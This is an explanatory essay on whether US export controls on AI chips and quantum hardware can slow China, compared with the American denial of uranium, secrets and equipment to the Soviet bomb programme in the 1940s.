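# Can the United States slow China's AI and quantum computing as it tried to slow the Soviet bomb?

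## What does it mean to slow a rival's technology?

From 1943 the United States tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting what it needed to build an atomic bomb. It kept its bomb designs secret and, with Britain, bought up uranium abroad to keep it from the Soviets. The Manhattan Project, an American-led wartime programme with British and Canadian partners, exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. No other country had one for four years, but the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Eleven days later, according to William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, the director of the CIA reported abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific to President Harry Truman. Truman announced the Soviet test to the public on 23 September.

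The current effort against China began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS strengthened those rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The United States also introduced controls on quantum hardware. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not import, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. A further rule against that practice took effect on 19 November 2026.

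Both efforts are examples of denial, a policy of keeping a rival from getting the goods, people or knowledge it needs to build a technology. Whether denial works depends partly on what "slow" means, and people use the word for at least four different results.

### What a bomb, an AI model and a quantum computer need

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin lists the minimum steps in building a bomb. A bomb programme must find uranium and turn it into material that will explode. An enrichment plant can do this by separating out the isotope that splits easily, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, or a reactor can convert part of the rest into plutonium. The programme must also design a weapon that it can deliver to a target.

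Americans in the 1940s disagreed about whether the physics or the industry was the hard part of building a bomb. Many physicists thought it was the physics. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it was the factories and the logistics. A government trying to slow a rival should lock up papers if the physicists are right, and hold back ore and machinery if Groves is. Gordin's account of what slowed the Soviet builders favours Groves. They were short of uranium, their heavy industry was in ruins and the civilian economy needed resources too, whereas their physicists had started on the theory in the middle of the war.

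A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, needs algorithms, data and compute, the processing power used to train and run it. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, a study of the US-Chinese rivalry in AI, Williams (2025) adds capital and skilled people. Most of the compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at the same time. The American company Nvidia is their best-known designer. Each GPU needs fast memory beside it. Developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of GPUs at once, so they also need a data centre to hold the chips and enough electricity to run it.

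A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of two states, whereas an ordinary bit holds one or the other. Control electronics send pulses to the qubits to set them, make them interact and read them out. The other equipment depends on the design. Qubits made from superconducting circuits work only in a dilution refrigerator, which cools them to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. Other designs hold single atoms or ions in place with electric fields or laser light. These don't need that refrigerator, but they need vacuum chambers and very steady lasers.

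### How a government denies them

An export control is a rule that forbids companies to send certain things abroad or requires them to get a licence first, meaning the government's permission for a given export. China proposed both kinds of rule in October 2026. Its list of 40 technologies would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

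A licence requirement can still come close to a ban. The American announcement *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, October 2022) set a "presumption of denial" for supplies to Chinese-owned advanced chip factories, meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. For factories in China owned by foreign multinationals, officials would decide case by case. Two factories in the same Chinese city could therefore apply for the same machine and get different answers.

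Many of the restricted goods are dual-use. The American regulation *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (BIS, 2013) defines a dual-use item as one with civil uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. An AI chip fits this definition because the same processor can train a shopping assistant or software for a weapon. BIS justified the 2022 controls by citing both Chinese military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Uranium had a much smaller market before the war. Gordin notes that its main industrial use was as a yellow colouring, so a government that cornered the supply affected few customers.

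Denial works best at a chokepoint, an input that the rival needs, that few suppliers make and that is hard to replace. Algorithms don't meet these conditions, because researchers publish many of them and anyone can copy a publication. Compute comes much closer, and Williams considers it the best place to slow China. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. But a chokepoint may last only until people find alternatives. In 1945 most experts believed that uranium was rare. Once governments had a reason to look for it, Gordin writes, they found that it was fairly plentiful.

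A government can withhold four kinds of things from a rival: materials, equipment, people and knowledge. For a bomb, these are uranium, a reactor or enrichment plant, physicists and engineers, and the weapon's design. The 2022 US controls mostly restricted equipment, but they also covered software and technical information, and required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories develop or make chips.

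Knowledge is the hardest of the four to deny, because a copy is as useful to a rival as the original and the owner may never notice the copying. The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project. Even without them, the basic science could no longer be kept secret. In his statement of 23 September 1949, reproduced by the Truman Library, Truman reminded Americans that nearly four years earlier he had passed on the scientists' view that the essential theory was "already widely known". But much of what bomb-builders learned by doing was in no textbook, and the same is true of much of what chip engineers know. This is one reason for restricting people as well as papers.

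### Four results that "slowing" can mean

Slowing a rival's technology most naturally means delaying its first success, for example from 1947 to 1949. This definition requires a recognisable goal, and even "having the bomb" was ambiguous. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. When Americans estimated how long the Soviet Union would take to "have the bomb", some could have meant that it would know how to make one, others that it would have a working reactor, test a device, own a sizable stockpile or be able to strike the American heartland. "Five years" could be an honest answer to any of these. An AI programme has no equivalent of the first test explosion, so anyone who claims that controls have delayed it by two years has to say which capability arrived two years late.

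Officials often have a longer lag in mind instead. The lag is the time by which a follower trails the leader at a given moment, whatever the cause. When the remote-access rule came out in November 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race." President Donald Trump suggested the same month that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Under a policy like that, China would eventually get each generation of chips, and the United States would try only to maintain the lag.

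Denial may also limit how much of a technology the rival has. A country with one bomb is in a very different position from a country with a hundred. Gordin attributes the Soviet leaders' silence after their 1949 test partly to fear that the United States would attack before they had built up a stockpile. For AI, the number of chips limits how many large models a country can train and how many people can use them. The wording of the latest American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), fits this aim. It applies to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to Chinese companies, which leaves room for small amounts. A country can succeed in making a technology long before it can make enough of it. In 2025, Williams expected Huawei's AI chips to match their rivals technically "soon enough", but doubted that China could make enough of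 them to meet its own demand.

Finally, the rival may get the same technology at the same time but pay more for it. Williams counts this among the purposes of the American controls, which he thinks both delay China and force it to sink capital into its own industry. He reports from Chinese customs data that Chinese chipmakers spent over $26 billion on older lithography machines in 2024. How much a higher cost matters depends on who is paying. Groves concluded that the Soviet economy could not support a bomb programme for many years. He did not foresee that Stalin would starve the civilian economy to pay for the programme and strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe. In China's AI industry, too, money may not be the tightest constraint. Williams quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his firm had never been short of money and that "bans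 on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Why a lag does not prove a delay

A delay is the time between when a rival reaches a capability and when it would have reached it without denial. Observers can measure a lag at least roughly, but they can't observe a delay because the date without denial is hypothetical.

Take an invented case. Country A builds a certain machine in 2030 and refuses to sell country B the parts. B builds the machine in 2034. The lag is four years, and it is compatible with all of the following:

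| When B would have succeeded without controls | When B did succeed | Lag behind A | Delay due to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 2034 | 4 years | None |
| 2031 | 2034 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 2035 | 2034 | 4 years | Minus 1 year |

In the top row, B had too few trained engineers until 2034, so imported parts would have gone unused. In the middle row, B mainly lacked the parts. In the bottom row, the controls alarmed B's government into funding a domestic industry it would otherwise have neglected, and B finished sooner than it would have by importing the parts. An observer who knows only the dates 2030 and 2034 cannot tell which row describes the world. A growing lag doesn't settle the question either. If A had worked faster and built its machine in 2028, the lag would have been six years, but every figure in the last column would have been the same.

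The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and about six weeks after the American Trinity test. Part of that lag must be due to the German invasion, which wrecked much of Soviet industry and would have delayed the project even if Washington had offered to sell Moscow all the uranium it wanted.

Forecasts from the time are little help in estimating when the Soviet Union would have had the bomb without American denial. In September 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union might explode a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would probably do so by mid-1953; Burr puts the actual test one to four years ahead of what analysts expected. Denial was already under way when the CIA made its forecast, so the error shows that the agency underrated the Soviet programme but doesn't measure how much denial slowed it. Forecasts by people who knew nothing of the American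 hold on uranium are not much more useful. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that another country could have a bomb in about five years, or around 1951. If a Soviet programme free of denial would have taken that long, then denial brought the Soviet bomb forward by two years, which is hard to believe.

The same care applies to China, and to all four results. Williams infers from Liang's complaint that the chip restrictions were preserving an American lead "for now". The complaint is decent evidence that DeepSeek wanted chips it could not get, so some delay is likely. But it doesn't show when DeepSeek would have trained a given model with all the chips it wanted. Higher spending needs a comparison too, because China's drive to build its own chip industry is older than the American controls, as Williams notes, citing the policy analyst Gregory Allen. Beijing would therefore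 have spent some of those billions anyway.

### How denial weakens

Leakage occurs when restricted goods, services or knowledge reach the rival despite the controls. It can be lawful, as with the rented chips, or unlawful, as in the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips by the Singapore company Megaspeed, reported in Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Domestic substitution occurs when the rival makes what it can no longer buy, or finds a way to do without it, as Huawei is attempting with its AI chips. Sanctions fatigue occurs when controls weaken over time as the burden on the countries and companies that apply them grows. That burden may include retaliation, since analysts told CNA in November 2026 that Beijing was ready to answer further American restrictions in kind.

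## How did the United States try to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union?

The United States withheld uranium, knowledge, people and equipment from the Soviet Union, but most of these measures had another purpose at first. Groves bought uranium because the Manhattan Project needed it, and his agents went looking for German physicists because they feared Hitler would get a bomb. By the end of 1944 they knew he would not, and the United States went on using much the same measures against the Soviet Union.

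### Buying up the uranium

Under the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, Britain and the United States set up the Combined Policy Committee, in which American, British and Canadian officials oversaw the bomb project and allocated scarce materials. A later agreement, which State Department files date to 13 June 1944, set up the Combined Development Trust. Groves chaired the Trust, which bought uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into another bomb material.

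Groves first had to find out where the uranium was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that he launched a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff searched tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. The museum also reports that the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

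The most important supplier was the Belgian Congo. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak (1944), set out the terms on 26 September in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*. A Belgian mining company would deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, and the Americans and British would help it get the supplies to reopen its mine. Belgium also gave the two governments first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until the company had fulfilled the contract and for ten years afterwards. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but could not use them to produce energy without American and British agreement. The three governments kept the deal a military secret.

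In two later contracts, the company pressed for a price tied to gold, which American law barred American negotiators from accepting. Britain therefore agreed to a gold clause for its share of the cost, and the United States paid a 15 per cent premium on its share, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

At the same meeting Groves said the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits and supplies worldwide. He hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years. In the Indian state of Travancore, mining of thorium-bearing sands had stopped and exports were under full control while British officials negotiated. The Trust wanted every uranium deposit in Portugal, although Groves described these only as large enough for "extensive experimental work". This suggests that the Trust wanted to keep the uranium from others as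 well as secure its own supply. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, saw no alternative to the policy until other powers could give adequate assurances, and the committee approved it.

Groves had summed up his survey for Patterson on 3 December 1945, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. He gave a separate estimate for each class of uranium:

| Class of uranium | Trust countries' share | Remainder |
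|---|---|---|
| Current output of countries already producing | 97% | 3%, countries not named |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be commercial | 60%, in South Africa | 40%, in Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs" | 35%, in the United States and India | 65%, in the Soviet Union and Argentina |

He put the Trust countries' share of the world's thorium at about 65 per cent, and warned that all his figures were rough approximations.

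The 97 per cent is therefore a share of what mines were producing in 1945. Groves credited the Trust countries with about a third of the low-grade deposits, and he told Patterson that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible. Later accounts sometimes treat the figure as a share of all uranium. The museum, for instance, wrongly says Groves reported that the Trust countries controlled "97% of worldwide uranium ore".

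Groves did not think the low-grade deposits would matter soon. He wrote in the memo that the Soviet Union's resources were far inferior and that it probably couldn't use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The committee heard that developing the low-grade deposits would take a revolution in extraction methods, and that there was no evidence of any high-grade Soviet ore. But Stalin was willing to disregard the costs, the exception Groves had allowed for, so the memo's conclusion did not hold.

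Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Belgian contract alone covered more than ten times that amount. If he was right, a rival could start with a small fraction of the world's supply. This should have worried him more than it did, because holding 97 per cent of current output did not guarantee that a rival would fail to find enough elsewhere.

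Some uranium went to the Soviet Union, then a wartime ally, before the Trust existed. In March 1943 American officials granted two licences to export uranium compounds there, according to evidence in the House Un-American Activities Committee's *Shipment of Atomic Material* (1950).

### What the government kept secret and what it published

The Manhattan Project's secrecy applied to allies as well as enemies. Britain and the United States promised in the Quebec Agreement to give third parties no information about the project, as the historian Andrew Brown describes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill that openness could prevent an arms race after the war, but they turned him down in September 1944. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for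 the bomb project, they agreed to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy" and to inquire into Bohr's activities.

Less than a year later, the American government itself released an official account of the project, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It came out in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and is usually known as the Smyth Report. Smyth explained in general terms how the project had produced plutonium and separated uranium, but left out how to build the weapon. A government starting its own programme could still learn from the report which approaches had worked.

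In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the historian Donald Steury says the Smyth Report may have helped the Soviets. He also mentions the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work. No secrecy law could have kept that knowledge from them after Hiroshima. The Americans had spent years and a great deal of money without that certainty.

Congress then had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime and how much anyone could publish about it. The army backed a first bill, but Congress and eventually Truman rejected it for giving the military too much power, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb. Senator Brien McMahon's bill replaced it. Brown writes that this bill originally offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries.

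A spy scandal helped end that prospect. In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press that a Soviet spy ring had been at work in Canada. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Liminal 1946* (2013) says he was not very worried about the ring itself, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought really important. The news helped him by damaging the opponents of secrecy. The section of McMahon's bill called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

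The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a category of "restricted data" that covered civilian as well as military information. People who passed on such data could face the death penalty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the law and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Congress largely kept the wartime controls, but not everything stayed secret. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Manhattan Project's declassification office had been fully at work since March.

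The Act most immediately affected Britain, because the Soviet Union already had no lawful access. American officials treated it as overriding their wartime agreements with the British, who secretly started their own weapons programme in January 1947. By then the Americans were badly short of uranium, while Britain was getting half of what the Congo shipped. After months of talks, the two governments agreed to give the United States more of the uranium and Britain some technical information. All this time Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent, was handling atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington.

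### German scientists and German uranium

Groves took charge of all American atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943. Just over a year later, his team had strong evidence that Germany was far behind, as the historian Vincent Houghton (2013) describes in *The Principal Uncertainty*. Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to question scientists, did some of this intelligence work.

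Germany had failed to build a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, but another country could still use what the Germans had learned. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section and later at the CIA, writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the Germans had worked out most of the theory of reactors. They also had experience making and casting uranium metal, and detailed designs for two plants to produce heavy water, which some reactors need. Nobody outside the United States and Britain had a comparable collection of knowledge, machines and materials.

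American and British forces set out to collect Germany's nuclear scientists and materials before anyone else did. They took both from their own occupation zones and from areas they had agreed to leave to France and the Soviet Union, before those countries' troops arrived. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, the head of Alsos, seized a stock of uranium at Stassfurt in central Germany on 17 April 1945. *Americans seize 1,100 pounds of uranium* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) gives the date, though the "pounds" in its title should probably be "tons".

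The Auer company had made the uranium metal for the German programme at Oranienburg, near Berlin. Its plant lay in the future Soviet zone, so the Allies bombed and destroyed it. They also interned ten leading German scientists near London, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg. They released the scientists only after Hiroshima, on terms meant to ensure that none would want to work in the Soviet Union.

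Many others went east. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl of the Auer company had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues who had made uranium metal with him. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had discovered a way to separate isotopes by passing a gas through a barrier, flew to Moscow that summer. The chemist Adolf Thiessen was in a Soviet camp with eighteen co-workers, waiting to follow. By the end of the year, according to Lowenhaupt, well over a hundred technicians were grouped around these and other leaders. Not all had a choice. The Soviets flew one candidate, the scientist Adolf Krebs, to Moscow for interviews without his consent, and he fled to the West once they let him go home.

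The Western Allies had caught the most famous scientists, but the Soviets more urgently needed people like Riehl, who knew how to run a uranium factory. Bombing Oranienburg had destroyed a plant but had not removed the people who could build another. Riehl went to work in Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow, and was soon producing uranium metal there. The Soviet government later gave him a Stalin Prize for his part in the bomb project.

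### Calcium, pumps and steel

Groves argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to repeat the Manhattan Project. If he was right, even modest Western equipment was worth withholding. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes the best-documented attempt, which concerned a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany.

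The plant made calcium, which a bomb programme could use to produce uranium metal. One way to separate uranium from the other elements in its ore is to turn it into uranium fluoride and heat that with calcium, which takes up the fluorine and leaves the metal. The calcium has to be extremely pure. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split other atoms. Certain impurities absorb neutrons so readily that even traces can stop this reaction. Ordinary calcium contains too many of these impurities, so the makers distil it by vaporising it in a very hot furnace under vacuum and collecting what condenses.

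In December 1946 an engineer from Bitterfeld told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January they had confirmed the report and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal. Lowenhaupt's section checked who else might need that much. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of far less pure calcium for radio valves, along with some alloys for railway bearings. American companies made three to five tons a year for all non-atomic purposes. No ordinary industry needed as much distilled calcium as the Soviets had ordered.

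An intelligence report covering the period to December 1947, now in the National Security Archive, reached the same conclusion from the Soviet specifications. The specifications allowed no detectable amount of several elements that matter mainly because they absorb neutrons. A source inside the plant had also provided papers for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, where Riehl was working.

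By then another engineer had sold the Americans his research papers, which showed where the plant was vulnerable. Bitterfeld was having trouble getting the heat-resistant steel for its stills. It was also waiting for vacuum pumps from Pfeiffer, a company in Wetzlar, in the American zone. The American military command in Europe immediately stopped all shipments of pumps and of this steel to the Soviet zone. The United States had already restricted its own exports of vacuum pumps in April 1946, which blocked a large order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York.

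Lowenhaupt writes that American officials put the pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946, and Steury writes that the same committee oversaw comprehensive restrictions from that date. Both must have the name wrong, because CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls against communist states, did not exist until 1949–50. They most probably mean the American government's own export controls, which the National Academies trace to a wartime defence law that Congress extended several times until it passed the Export Control Act of 1949. The United States could stop an order placed in New York, or a shipment from a part of Germany that its army occupied, without a committee of allies. American authorities also handled other atomic exports themselves. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC 58/3* discussion show that the commissioners put off a decision on export licences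 for particle accelerators.

Steury's word "comprehensive" is also too strong. According to Lowenhaupt's earlier article, a group of Soviet buyers at Amtorg bought about $3 million worth of goods between December 1946 and June 1948 that American intelligence later linked to the atomic programme. The goods included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste. One buyer also tried to get the leak detectors that American factories used in separating uranium.

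The shortage of pumps did hold back production at Bitterfeld. The intelligence report describes distillation as the plant's main bottleneck. In theory the stills could produce about 500 kilograms a day from the calcium alloy the plant had begun to use, but in September 1947 they produced between 100 and 300. The engineers had to connect several stills to one pump, so a single breakdown stopped them all. But the low output was partly due to trouble meeting the purity specification, which had nothing to do with American controls. Pfeiffer had also been late with its pumps before the Americans stopped the deliveries, so Bitterfeld might have been short of them anyway.

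Bitterfeld still produced a useful amount of calcium despite the slowdown. According to the report, it had made 112 tons of distilled calcium by the end of 1947, about half of it of reasonably satisfactory purity. At two tons of uranium per ton of calcium, that half was enough to make about 110 tons of uranium metal. American analysts later estimated that two large plutonium reactors would need about 200 tons for their first loading. On those figures, Bitterfeld had already supplied enough good calcium for one reactor, although the ban on pumps was only months old.

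The Soviets were also preparing to do without Bitterfeld. Between October 1946 and March 1947 they had its engineers draw up plans for calcium plants in the Soviet Union. Distillation at Bitterfeld stopped in July 1948 for about a year, and Lowenhaupt attributes this to the start of a Soviet distillation plant. He calls it "problematical" how much the export controls slowed the Soviet programme, if at all. He is surer that they forced industry in the Soviet bloc to make a wider range of products quickly. This domestic substitution left the Soviets with factories that no Western government could cut off.

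British and American intelligence officers also considered sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, suggested contaminating the calcium so that the uranium made with it would fail in a reactor. British intelligence had an agent inside the plant, and the Americans agreed to supply the contaminant. The two sides spent months preparing the plan, called Operation Spanner, but then distillation at the plant stopped, and the agent refused to go ahead because he thought he would be caught. He had still done nothing when the Soviets tested their bomb in August 1949.

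## How much did denial delay the Soviet bomb?

Denial probably delayed the first Soviet test by some months, and the evidence supports a delay of about two years at most. The estimate is imprecise because the uranium shortage was only one of several causes of delay, and the Soviets overcame it sooner than American analysts realised.

### From a laboratory to a test

Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before the Manhattan Project existed. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need only about ten kilograms of material, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway’s Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The German invasion that June stopped their work. On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered the work to restart, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge, but it remained a small research project for three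 years. Kurchatov's Moscow laboratory had fewer than a hundred people in early 1945, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000).

The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to turn the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who also oversaw the police. Holloway (2004) writes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* that Stalin put enormous pressure on the new industry for quick results.

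Kurchatov's first reactor, a small experimental one in Moscow, started up on 25 December 1946. A much larger reactor in the Urals, built to produce plutonium for bombs, first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948. The test followed on 29 August 1949. The American dates make a useful comparison:

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years, 3 weeks |
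| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years, 6 weeks |

The Soviet Union started its first reactor four years after the United States did, then took only three weeks longer than the United States to get from there to a first bomb test. Most of the lag therefore dates from before 1947, and much of that from before August 1945, when Stalin had not yet made the bomb a priority. But the Soviets had a copy of the American design and might have been expected to get from reactor to test faster than the Americans had, so something was probably still slowing them down.

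The Soviets thought they were late. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and that Beria had to write to Stalin to say they would miss the date. Ordinary engineering trouble caused some of the delay. Holloway recalled that problems with plutonium production closed the first reactor for a year. A full year is hard to fit into the fourteen and a half months between the start of the Urals reactor and the test, but even a much shorter closure would have caused a delay unrelated to American policy.

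### Where the uranium came from

The first Soviet bomb needed only kilograms of plutonium, but the reactors that made the plutonium needed tons of uranium, and Kurchatov had very little. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the shortage to the 1920s and 1930s, when almost all the known Soviet deposits lay in one part of Central Asia and held scattered, low-grade ore. The ore at one of the main mines, Tiuia-Muiun, contained between 0.14 and 4.52 per cent uranium oxide. Extracting uranium from such ore cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal, and the scientists who wanted it could not show the government a practical use for it. In 1936 the miners at Tiuia-Muiun hit groundwater and the mine closed.

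The wartime government reopened another mine, at Taboshar, and searched widely in 1943 and 1944 without finding any new deposits. Beria's secret police then took over the mines and sent prisoners to work in them. By the spring of 1945, only 430 tons of ore were available. Steury says Soviet ore often contained as little as one or two per cent uranium. At that grade, the whole stock held between four and nine tons of uranium.

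The Soviet Union was already short of uranium before the Americans and British began buying it up. Their purchases kept the Soviets from importing rich ore from the Congo, which would have been the easy remedy.

These figures, from Mellor and Oleynikov, show how far short the programme was and what relieved it:

| Date | Stock or need | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1940 | Uranium in hand | 1.5 |
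| Spring 1945 | Low-grade ore available | 430 |
| May 1945 | Uranium oxide available to Kurchatov's laboratory | 7 |
| Mid-1945 | Oxide and other compounds found in Germany | 300 |
| December 1946 | Uranium in the first reactor | 46 |
| June 1948 | First load of the plutonium reactor | 150 |

The rows do not all measure the same material. A ton of oxide yields at most about 0.85 to 0.9 tons of metal, and some is lost in processing. Even so, the German find was in theory large enough to supply both reactors.

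Finding the uranium took persistence and some luck. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany in May 1945 and searched Berlin more or less at random. At a factory that had made gas masks, a bookkeeper pointed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons, but the destination was missing. Soviet counterintelligence arrested and interrogated a Rohes manager, who said the uranium was in Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists tried nine before they reached Neustadt am Glewe, where they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery.

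Another Soviet team found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide that had survived the bombing of Oranienburg. Denial worked better at Stassfurt, where the Western Allies removed about three times as much uranium as the Soviets found in all of Germany. If the Allies had left it there, Kurchatov would have had more than a thousand extra tons in 1945, but he probably couldn't have used them quickly. He already had several times as much uranium as his first reactor needed, and he still took about eighteen months to get that reactor running.

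Much of that time went on turning uranium oxide into metal pure enough for a reactor. Riehl and the other German specialists at the Elektrostal uranium plant first purified uranium by repeated crystallisation, which was slow. They then switched to a method using ether, which dissolves the uranium compound and leaves most of the impurities behind in water. According to Oleynikov, Riehl learned of this method from a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, so the American government helped the Soviets past one obstacle to a first reactor by publishing it. Riehl's colleagues bought the equipment from a ceramics factory in the Soviet zone of Germany and were ready to use it by June 1946.

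Impurities remained a problem. In November 1946, a month before the reactor started, the metal from Elektrostal contained nearly a hundred times the permitted amount of boron, which can stop a chain reaction. The staff suspected the German calcium and their own graphite moulds before tracing the contamination to a bad batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl instead attributed it to the oxide, recalling that his old company had stored it in a shed previously used for boric acid and that Soviet officers had swept up the last of it from the floor, along with the dirt. Under either explanation, more ore would not have prevented the contamination.

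The longer-term supply came from Eastern Europe. The Soviets knew of the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia but did not expect much from it. In 1946 they discovered very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the German side of the border. A Soviet company called Wismut ran the mines there. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Eastern Europe supplied most of the early project's uranium. By 1946 the Soviets were also mining deposits in the Urals, and from 1947 a plant in Ukraine processed the poorer ores from Soviet mines.

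Mellor writes that a lack of uranium stalled the bomb programme in the first few years after the war. That is plausible for the programme as a whole, which had to plan several reactors and supply them for years. It is less plausible for the first two reactors, because the captured oxide was roughly enough for them. The shortage may have affected them indirectly by making managers cautious about committing scarce material, but the quantities alone do not show that either reactor had to wait for ore.

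### Spies, captured equipment and forced labour

Secrecy was the other main part of American denial, and Soviet agents defeated much of it. In October 1941 a British government study concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through an agent in London. Beria suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the study. Kurchatov read it about a year later and judged that very good physicists had written it.

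The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico with the British team in 1944. He told the Soviets that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, but stray neutrons from spontaneous splitting would set plutonium off before the pieces had properly come together, making the explosion feeble. The Soviets had no plutonium to test, so they could not have discovered this problem by experiment until much later. Fuchs also described the American solution, implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides much faster than one piece can be fired into another. He gave the Soviets a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions. Khariton, who ran the Soviet bomb laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the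 American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book of that name, reports his view that espionage saved the Soviets months or even years. It gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when they could have built a bomb without espionage, which implies a saving of between a year and a half and a little over three years. The United States might have gained that much extra delay if it had kept its secrets.

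The German specialists' contribution is harder to estimate. Most of the famous ones worked on enriching uranium, and the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, too late for the first bomb. The Germans who mattered most to the 1949 bomb were the fourteen at Elektrostal. Riehl's honours after the test matched those of the plant's Soviet director, and two of his German colleagues won lesser prizes.

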